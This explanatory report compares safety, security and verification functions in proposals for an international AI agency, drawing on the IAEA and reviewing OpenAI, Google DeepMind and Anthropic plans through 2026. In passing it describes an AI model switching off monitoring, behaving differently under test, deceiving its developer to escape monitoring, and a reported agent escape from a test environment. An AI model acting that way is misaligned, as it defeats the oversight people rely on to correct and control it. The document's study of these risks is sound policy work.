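# Safety, security and verification functions in proposals for an international AI agency

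## What safety, security and verification mean, and how the nuclear agency handles each

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Company leaders, the UN Secretary-General and academics have called for one since 2023, often as "an IAEA for AI". Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation that governments founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and prevent its use in weapons programmes.

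An "IAEA for AI" can mean an agency that makes AI systems safe, one that makes them secure, or one that verifies that states and companies keep their promises about AI. People who want an IAEA for AI may therefore have in mind agencies with almost no powers in common.

The same few AI terms come up in safety, security and verification. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training one involves an enormous calculation over a large body of data and produces a file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who copies the file can run it on other machines. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how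 well its protections against misuse hold.

The safety function uses standards, tests and incident reports to prevent harm from an AI system's own failures or unintended behaviour. For example, if a company builds a model that writes software unsupervised, testers might check whether the model will switch off monitoring of its work when the monitoring slows it down. The worst safety outcome is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

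Security means protecting AI systems from people who would steal, sabotage or misuse them. For example, a company's access rules can stop an engineer bribed by a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights.

Verification means checking that states or companies keep their commitments, using methods that a distrustful party can accept. For example, if two rival governments agree not to train models beyond a certain size, each will want evidence that does not rely on the other's word.

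Safety and security overlap. Testers who check whether a model would help an amateur make a nerve agent are working on misuse, which the definitions above put under security, yet they run much the same evaluations as colleagues who study accidents. The IAEA (2022) acknowledges in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* that there is no exact distinction between the two general terms. As a rule of thumb, it says that security concerns intentional actions by people, while safety concerns harmful consequences whatever the cause. By that rule, a model that misbehaves with nobody directing it is a safety problem, even if its behaviour looks deliberate.

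### Three visitors to one data centre

In a hypothetical example, three visitors arrive at a data centre where a company is training a frontier model. The host country has signed a treaty that limits the computation in any one training run.

A safety tester hardly needs access to the building and could do most of the work from another continent, given a good connection and a cooperative company. The tester examines how the model responds to thousands of awkward requests, whether it behaves differently when it can detect a test, what went wrong in earlier versions, and whether those failures were recorded.

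The security assessor checks who can access the model's weights, whether one person acting alone could copy them, how the company vets its cleaners and system administrators, and how soon anyone would notice a large data transfer overnight. The model's behavior matters little in this assessment, so a well-behaved model on a poorly guarded server fails.

Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector visits a hall that holds 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million operations, or roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the limit. But training runs use only part of a chip's rated speed. At 40 per cent, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵, which is within the limit. Counting chips therefore gives the inspector only an upper bound. To determine whether the company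 complied, the inspector also needs records of what the chips were doing, and some reason to believe that nobody has falsified them.

That last requirement sets the inspector apart from the tester and the assessor. They can usually treat the company as a partner, because it loses money when its model fails or leaks. The inspector has to consider that the company and its government may be cheating. The inspector may also be a citizen of the rival state, and therefore a security risk in the assessor's view.

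### Nuclear safety: standards and peer review

The IAEA handles safety, security and verification for nuclear energy, each on a different legal basis. Article III of its founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, authorises it to set safety standards that protect health and minimise danger to life and property. The Agency must apply these standards to its own operations and to any operation that uses material, equipment or information it has supplied. It applies them to a state's other operations only if the state asks. The standards do not legally bind countries, and member states apply them at their own discretion, as Madsen explains in *Know the IAEA Safety Standards*, an introduction on the Agency's website.

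The Agency's safety standards have more influence than their voluntary status suggests. Expert committees review each draft, member states comment on it, and the finished text represents a consensus on what a high level of safety requires. Countries that choose to apply a standard often adopt it in their national regulations. It then binds plant operators, and the national regulator enforces it, not the Agency.

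The Statute also gives the Agency a stronger power over nuclear projects it supplies. Article XII lets it require health and safety measures and send inspectors to check them. States accept these conditions in order to get the uranium. AI proposals rarely have the means to copy this power, since an AI agency with no chips or models to supply would have nothing equivalent to offer in return.

States added a binding treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and requires each party to maintain, among other things, a regulatory body, a framework of safety law and emergency plans. It does not provide for inspections. The IAEA's overview, *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, describes it as an "incentive" convention with a non-coercive peer review, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative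 (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, notes that it contains no verification provisions.

Peer review here means that governments review each other's reports. Roughly every three years, each party reports on how it meets its obligations. The other parties send written questions, and the reporting state answers them. Delegations then meet in Vienna, discuss the reports in groups, and agree by consensus on a short review of every country.

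The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives a fair picture of how well this works. Before the April 2026 meeting, the parties exchanged 5,481 written questions, and only 79 were never answered. But 11 of the 98 parties did not attend, 13 filed no report, and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less. China, which runs dozens, filed late. The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. The only consequence a party can expect for ignoring a suggestion is a question about it at the next meeting.

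The IAEA says the process has made plants safer because states assess themselves, read one another's reports and share good practice. These features of the process are sensible grounds for expecting an improvement in safety, but they do not measure one.

### Nuclear security: guidance, help and national control

The IAEA has less authority over security than over safety or verification. Article III of its Statute lists the Agency's functions, and security is not among them. The nearest provision is Article IX, which requires the Agency to guard nuclear material in its own possession against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, but does not cover material held by others.

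In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, sharply distinguishes the agency's role in verification from its role in security. The agency verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, work it calls safeguards. In security, it provides services when states request them, and Nilsson describes the responsibility for security as "solely" national.

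Some rules on nuclear security are binding. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, obliges its parties to protect nuclear material during international transport and to make theft and similar acts crimes under their own law. A 2005 Amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also sets out twelve principles for a national system. For example, a state must have a legal framework and a competent authority, the licence holder has the prime responsibility for protecting the site, and protection should be graded to the danger, so that two kilograms of plutonium are guarded more heavily than twenty grams. States need to apply the principles only as far as is reasonable and practicable. Nilsson counted 165 parties to the Convention and 137 to the Amendment in April 2025.

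Under the Amendment, responsibility for a physical protection regime inside a country "rests entirely with that State", according to the UK government's published text.

The Agency's remaining role in security is to help states. Since 2006 it has published guidance documents on nuclear security, 48 by Nilsson's count. Following them is voluntary. It also offers training and peer reviews. Its role is probably this modest partly because a candid account of how a site guards its plutonium would also show how to steal it. Nilsson stresses that information about protection at a particular site must stay confidential and, when it has to be shared, should go only to those who need to know. A government can use this advice as an excuse to show an international body very little.

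An international AI agency would face the same difficulty with its security function. A company can describe its general approach to guarding model weights without much risk, but the details an outsider would need to judge whether the approach works would also be useful to a thief.

### Nuclear safeguards: agreements and inspectors

Verification made the IAEA famous, and most people seem to picture it when they hear "an IAEA for AI". The Agency calls its verification system "safeguards", meaning the accounting and inspection that detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The term can mislead because AI companies use it for the filters and refusals that keep a model from helping with a cyberattack.

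The Statute gives inspectors broad rights. Under Article XII they have "access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose occupation involves the relevant material, as needed to account for that material and check compliance. Officials of the host state may accompany them but may not delay them. These rights apply only where the Agency assists a project or the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, and only to the extent relevant to that arrangement. The Statute alone does not give inspectors access to a state. As NTI's profile of the organisation, *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, explains, the Agency and the state must first conclude a formal safeguards agreement.

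States sign such agreements because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude one that covers all its nuclear material. A government consents once, when it joins the treaty and signs the agreement, and afterwards cannot lawfully refuse a visit just because it is unwelcome. The five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons are exempt from this requirement. An AI treaty modelled on this one would exempt the countries with the most advanced models, which are the ones that advocates of verification most want to check.

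Verification starts with the state's own account of the form, quantity and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors visit the facilities, compare the records with what they find, check the IAEA's own instruments and confirm the physical inventory. NTI distinguishes ad hoc inspections, which verify a state's initial report, from routine inspections and from special inspections for unusual circumstances. It also lists visits to confirm a facility's design. A further, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, allows more extensive access and aims at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had additional protocols in force.

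In 2025, IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. The Agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These totals come from a video the Agency showed at a symposium in Vienna in November 2026, as reported by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of this effort goes into monitoring material between visits. A seal, for example, shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspector left. Nobody has yet settled what the equivalent would be for computer chips, which can run a permitted calculation at one time and a forbidden one at another.

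Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that supervises the Agency. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all Agency members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied material back, and the Agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. The Security Council decides on any stronger measures.

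A binding agreement gives inspectors a right of entry but does not ensure that they can get in, as Iran's case shows. In February 2026, Iran told the Agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to the IAEA (2026). By October, the Agency had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

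### Four questions for any proposal

Nuclear treaties bind states on safety, security and safeguards, but international inspectors check compliance only under safeguards. A proposal for a binding AI treaty may therefore still give its agency no power to inspect, leaving it only to hold meetings and receive national reports.

Readers can see how proposals differ by asking which function each one gives the agency, what power the agency has, over whom, and who sees the results.

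An international agency's powers can range from advising to testing, inspecting and compelling. An agency that only advises publishes standards and sends experts to those who invite them. One with the power to test runs evaluations on models that developers hand over, either voluntarily or because national law requires it. The power to inspect lets staff enter a site to check whether a declaration is true. An agency with the power to compel can order a company or state to change course and penalise refusal. The IAEA advises on safety and security and inspects under safeguards, but it has little power to compel beyond withdrawing its own help. It does nothing closely comparable to testing AI models. Its inspectors take samples to check whether a state has declared its material honestly, while national regulators judge whether a reactor is well designed.

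In using these powers, the IAEA always deals with a state. Even when it inspects a privately owned plant, the government has the duty to let it in. Private companies build most frontier models, so the designer of an AI agency has to decide whether it deals with those companies directly or works through their governments. It also matters whether the rules apply to every country or only the few with frontier developers.

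The question about results gets the least attention, and it is the one on which nuclear practice varies most between functions. Peer review of safety tends to be open. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each national report goes to all the other parties, and the IAEA posts it online ninety days after the meeting unless the party that wrote it objects. At their 2026 meeting, however, the Contracting Parties noted that only twelve of them had put their reports on the Agency's site. Safeguards rely on confidentiality. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty, and their findings go to the Board.

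In the imagined data centre, the safety tester's results might be worth publishing almost in full, so that other developers can check for the same fault. The security assessor's list of weak points should go only to the company and perhaps its government. The treaty inspector's finding is useful only if the rival government sees enough of the evidence to believe it.

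## OpenAI's proposals, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has called for international oversight of AI several times since May 2023. At first it wanted an authority with the power to inspect and restrict AI developers. By November 2026 it was instead proposing that developers agree on limits among themselves, without naming anyone to check compliance.

### The agency OpenAI asked for in 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed AI far more capable than any system of the time. They thought it conceivable that AI would outdo experts in most fields within ten years. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" with authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute.

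The first is to "inspect systems". This could mean verification, as when a nuclear inspector compares a declaration with what is in the building. It could equally mean studying how a model behaves, which is safety work, and the proposal does not specify which. The agency could also require audits, which could serve all three functions because an auditor might examine anything from test results to door locks. Testing for compliance with safety standards is clearly a safety function.

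The agency could restrict how widely a developer deploys a model, for instance by limiting it to a few hundred approved users. Such a restriction serves safety if the worry is how the model behaves, and security if the worry is who might misuse it. The last power on the list, over "levels of security", is a security function. Presumably, the agency would set a minimum level.

They added that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the idea workable. Such tracking is a form of verification, and it is easier because large numbers of chips use so much electricity. If each chip and its cooling draw about a kilowatt, the hypothetical hall of 20,000 chips in the previous section would need 20 megawatts continuously for three months, which would be hard to hide from a power company. However, the electricity meter would not show whether the chips were training a new model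 or answering customers' questions.

An agency with all these powers would be much stronger than the IAEA, which can compel very little and deals only with states. OpenAI's agency would have authority over "any effort" above the threshold, but OpenAI did not explain how it would get that authority over a company whose government refused.

OpenAI did not put a number on the threshold. A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure it properly until the model exists. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would work without licences or audits. OpenAI placed the AI systems of 2023 below the threshold because it judged their risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

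Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of the measures the agency might one day require, and individual countries would follow. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

OpenAI also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by the new agency's power. It did not want to stop development altogether, arguing that this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

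### A looser request in New Delhi

Altman repeated the comparison on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. By then he thought early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He said that "the world may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). The only ability he specified for such a body was to respond rapidly when circumstances change. He did not mention inspections, audits or restrictions on deployment.

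Coordination could serve safety, security or verification, so the speech says little about what the agency would do. Speed is also an odd requirement for a body modelled on the IAEA, which has a three-year review cycle and takes several steps to bring an inspector's finding to the Security Council.

Other parts of the speech may explain why Altman asked for less. He warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and argued that sharing control means accepting some failures to avoid one enormous one. That argument is also a reason to be wary of a powerful world authority.

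Two months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say that the agencies could order OpenAI to wait.

### The June 2026 blueprint and the US testing centre

OpenAI's most detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), is a blueprint for a US federal law. It gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements.

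Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member, and its staff would have access to classified computers and to government experts on cyberattacks and weapons. Once CAISI had enough people and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

CAISI's testers would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. They could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline fixed in law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

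Private organisations would do much of the remaining checking. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine the developer's model security, internal use of AI and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. Developers would also have to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, and report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to sensitive weights.

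| Power of the 2023 agency | Function | Who would have the job under the 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Test against safety standards | Safety | CAISI, before public release |
| Inspect systems | Safety or verification | CAISI and certified private assessors |
| Require audits | Any of the three | US law, with private auditors |
| Restrict deployment | Safety and security | The developer decides, though federal agencies could not use unevaluated models |
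| Set levels of security | Security | US law, with certified private assessors |
| Track compute and energy | Verification | Nobody |

Safety testing and security requirements therefore moved from an international body to a national one, and the power to stop a release disappeared.

Verification is harder to hand to a national regulator, because a national regulator cannot reassure a rival government. If CAISI announced that an American company had kept to a limit, officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe it. OpenAI hopes that the network of national AI safety institutes could, over time, develop methods and "confidence-building measures" for governments to assess whether agreed safeguards are working. But the blueprint refers to cooperation among democratic nations, which are not the ones that distrust each other most. It also treats compute as an American advantage to be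 protected with stronger export controls. A government trying to keep chips out of a rival's data centres will find it harder to ask for inspections there.

The blueprint has no later stage at which an international authority takes over, and its evaluator, which cannot block a release, is weaker than an agency that could restrict one. A sympathetic reader could still see the blueprint as the second step OpenAI described in 2023, in which countries would act before any agency existed. Altman's remark in New Delhi supports that reading.

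The plan also depends on measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which researchers have no agreed way to do, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several of its rules rely on the term. Because a developer may proceed if CAISI misses a deadline, the evaluation would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Khan suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

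### A forum that offers access, and the charge of self-interest

Later in June, Altman took the idea of an international forum to the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* describes a lunch where heads of government and AI executives discussed a forum, perhaps led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. Altman argued for such a forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

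The offer of access gives the forum a bargaining tool that most proposed AI agencies lack. States would accept its rules to get the models, much as they accept the IAEA's conditions to get uranium. But the models belong to companies, not to the forum, and the US government can cut off foreign customers, as it did with two of Anthropic's models the week before the G7 lunch.

Altman again cited the IAEA as a precedent, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. As reported, the forum has a safety function but no inspectors. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question", because companies train their models in data centres where outsiders can observe little.

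OpenAI would benefit commercially from such a forum. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told reporters at the G7 that common standards might help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", which would also let OpenAI keep selling to foreign customers.

Khan reports that much of the early commentary on the June blueprint asked why OpenAI had written it. Khan concentrates on whether the plan would work, but finds several places where it suits the company. OpenAI limits "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are behind most AI regulation and cost a product business money. Khan calls this choice defensible but convenient. Compulsory audits and evaluations could impose costs on a start-up trying to reach the frontier. A regulator that keeps updating its standards will keep hearing from the most technically capable company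 involved. The proposed federal law would override state laws on the same risks, possibly before the federal system was ready to replace them.

OpenAI publicly justifies its position by arguing that no single lab, company or special interest should decide how fast AI advances, and that the law should target the highest risks without entrenching the industry's current structure. Some of its terms would also burden OpenAI itself. It asks for compulsory evaluations, whereas the White House's order that June relied on voluntary ones, and it opposes a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm.

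The charge of self-interest is most convincing on the power to block a release. In 2023 OpenAI was willing to let an agency restrict deployment, but the agency did not exist and the restrictions would have applied only to future systems. By 2026 the government had a testing centre, CAISI, and OpenAI had frontier models to sell. OpenAI then asked that the centre only advise. It says CAISI should build expertise first and can take on new responsibilities later. That is a sound argument against letting CAISI block releases now, but OpenAI could easily have added that CAISI should get this power once it is competent.

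### Common standards at the Security Council

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI safety, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). Two days later Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes the main request, for "a mechanism" to produce national and international standards that complement each other.

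The standards would cover how to measure capabilities, assess risks, judge whether safeguards are good enough and keep human oversight meaningful as systems act more independently. Altman also wanted fast and accurate incident reports, so that other countries and companies could learn from a failure before a worse one happened. Both are safety work, and OpenAI has kept safety standards at the international level more consistently than any other part of its 2023 request.

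Third, Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities and threats. A hospital or power company could use such a warning to defend itself against an AI-assisted attack, so the channels would limit the damage from misuse. They would do little to stop a spy from copying a model's weights, a problem that OpenAI had assigned in June to companies and US law.

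Altman also returned to verification, in a weaker form. He said common standards would let countries "compare evidence, verify compliance, and have a shared language". Two governments need the same definitions before they can agree that somebody has broken a limit, but they also need access to evidence and a reason to think it genuine, neither of which a shared standard provides.

Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI wanted the US government to lead the effort, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected global arrangements for AI.

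### Limits measured by perplexity

Two months later, OpenAI returned to its 2023 idea of limiting the pace of progress, this time without an agency. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

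The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They wanted shared rules so that a cautious lab would not fall behind its rivals. They said OpenAI had paid "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes's short commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

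OpenAI does have a measure in mind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model reads a text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, its loss is

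L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A lower score means better prediction.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the first model in OpenAI's published series, and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token is about 37 per cent at 0.99, 47 per cent at 0.76, and around 50 per cent between 0.70 and 0.68.

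Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects current ways of auditing models to work less well as the models improve, so one possible milestone is developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

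Perplexity has an advantage over the 2023 compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation, so a fixed number of FLOP permits more capability every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply from Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but for this reason thought it much better than compute alone. Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors, a drawback that Pachocki had acknowledged.

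Perplexity is harder to verify than compute, though, because an outsider can estimate compute from chips and electricity but can measure perplexity only by running the model. The labs' scores are also not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same document, a lab that splits the document into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.90 per token, while a lab that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.72.

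Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete pacing regime would have to mitigate.

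One difficulty is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued that if labs agreed to cap pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

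Kaplan also mentioned outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the labs. Such an evaluator could run the same secret text through every lab's model and measure the loss per character, which would make the scores comparable. This test would cover only the models that a lab chose to show. To find hidden models, an inspector would have to track chips and electricity, a method OpenAI suggested in 2023.

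## Proposals from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their own plans in the summer of 2026. Both plans would have outsiders test frontier models under American rules and would leave international arrangements for later. They differ mainly on whether government or industry should run the testing and how soon anyone could stop a release.

### A research centre and a monitor

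Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, used to call for a more international approach. In a 2023 interview with *The Guardian*, he suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. He also wanted equivalents of CERN and the IAEA for AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

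CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund jointly so that scientists from many countries can share machines too expensive for any one country. Its AI counterpart would do safety research, which might include working out how to test a model for deception, but it would have no authority over the companies that build models. Verification, which means checking on those companies, would presumably fall to the IAEA equivalent. It is not clear that either body would protect model weights from theft.

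Hassabis still liked the idea of joint research in January 2026. An interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so" (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

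But he had become less hopeful about governments. After an inconclusive AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that AI rules work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach.

### A standards body that copies Wall Street's

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis published a detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which asks the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI along the lines of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The plan does not include an equivalent of CERN or the IAEA.

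FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Its board has more governors who represent the public than governors from the industry.

The new body would need substantial funding to hire leading experts and buy enough compute for large-scale testing, and AI companies would likewise provide most of it. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

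The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and whichever country it came from. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would encourage the frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, keep up strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

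At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Other tests would check for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. Testers would also check that the model adds a digital watermark to AI-generated images and writes out its reasoning in readable form.

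Companies would help write the early tests. The body would later develop its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months.

Suppose a lab gives a model to testers on 30 January and plans to launch it on 1 March. In mid-February, the testers find that the model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. During the voluntary stage, the lab could still launch it. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thought this requirement could follow quickly, but he did not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Congress or a federal agency would presumably have to make them compulsory.

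The body Hassabis proposed could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. Reviewing models before release would do little to enforce a slowdown, because a lab could train a stronger model for its own use without releasing it. The body would need to see inside the labs between releases, and Hassabis did not propose giving it that access.

He called the American scheme a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and hoped it would spur other countries to reach a consensus. He did not propose a treaty or an international body to take over from it.

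Nine days later, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought it could be a reasonable choice but worried about how it would be funded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of those ratings were far too generous. The three therefore wanted AI companies to pay only for shared testing equipment, and neutral funders to pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

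Keeping information secret is a harder problem. They pointed out that tests of frontier models would soon produce information that is a national security asset, which FINRA's examinations have never done. A body with early access to every lab's models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could reduce the danger by testing models remotely on the companies' own servers, but a thief could still learn a great deal from its list of what each model can do.

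The same writers doubted that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would readily accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. That is a serious problem for Hassabis's plan, which relied on other countries choosing to follow.

### Amodei's aviation regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a stronger regulator a month earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can ground the aircraft later. Amodei wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model with unacceptable risks.

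The rules detailed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The hypothetical hall of 20,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. Much of the exemption for smaller developers would therefore come from the financial test.

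Companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. An incident could be the theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

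At least one independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish an opinion. Anthropic recognised that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. To address this, it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

Each company would also have to protect its model weights against outsiders and its own staff, hire or train people to attack its defences, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. The public would get only a general description. Evaluators would need good security too, because some would handle models without the usual protections against misuse.

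The agency's power to block a release would be less like the FAA's than Amodei's comparison suggests. Anthropic offered lawmakers a range of options and said they could begin with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing report, an evaluator who had too little access, or a finding by the company or its evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. Another option would require it to go to court first. The framework also does not clearly require an evaluator's approval before each launch, whereas prior approval is the main point of certifying an aircraft.

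Anthropic wanted these limits to prevent overreach, and Amodei wrote that the government must not use the power for political favouritism. The US order cutting foreign customers off from two of Anthropic's models came a day after his essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

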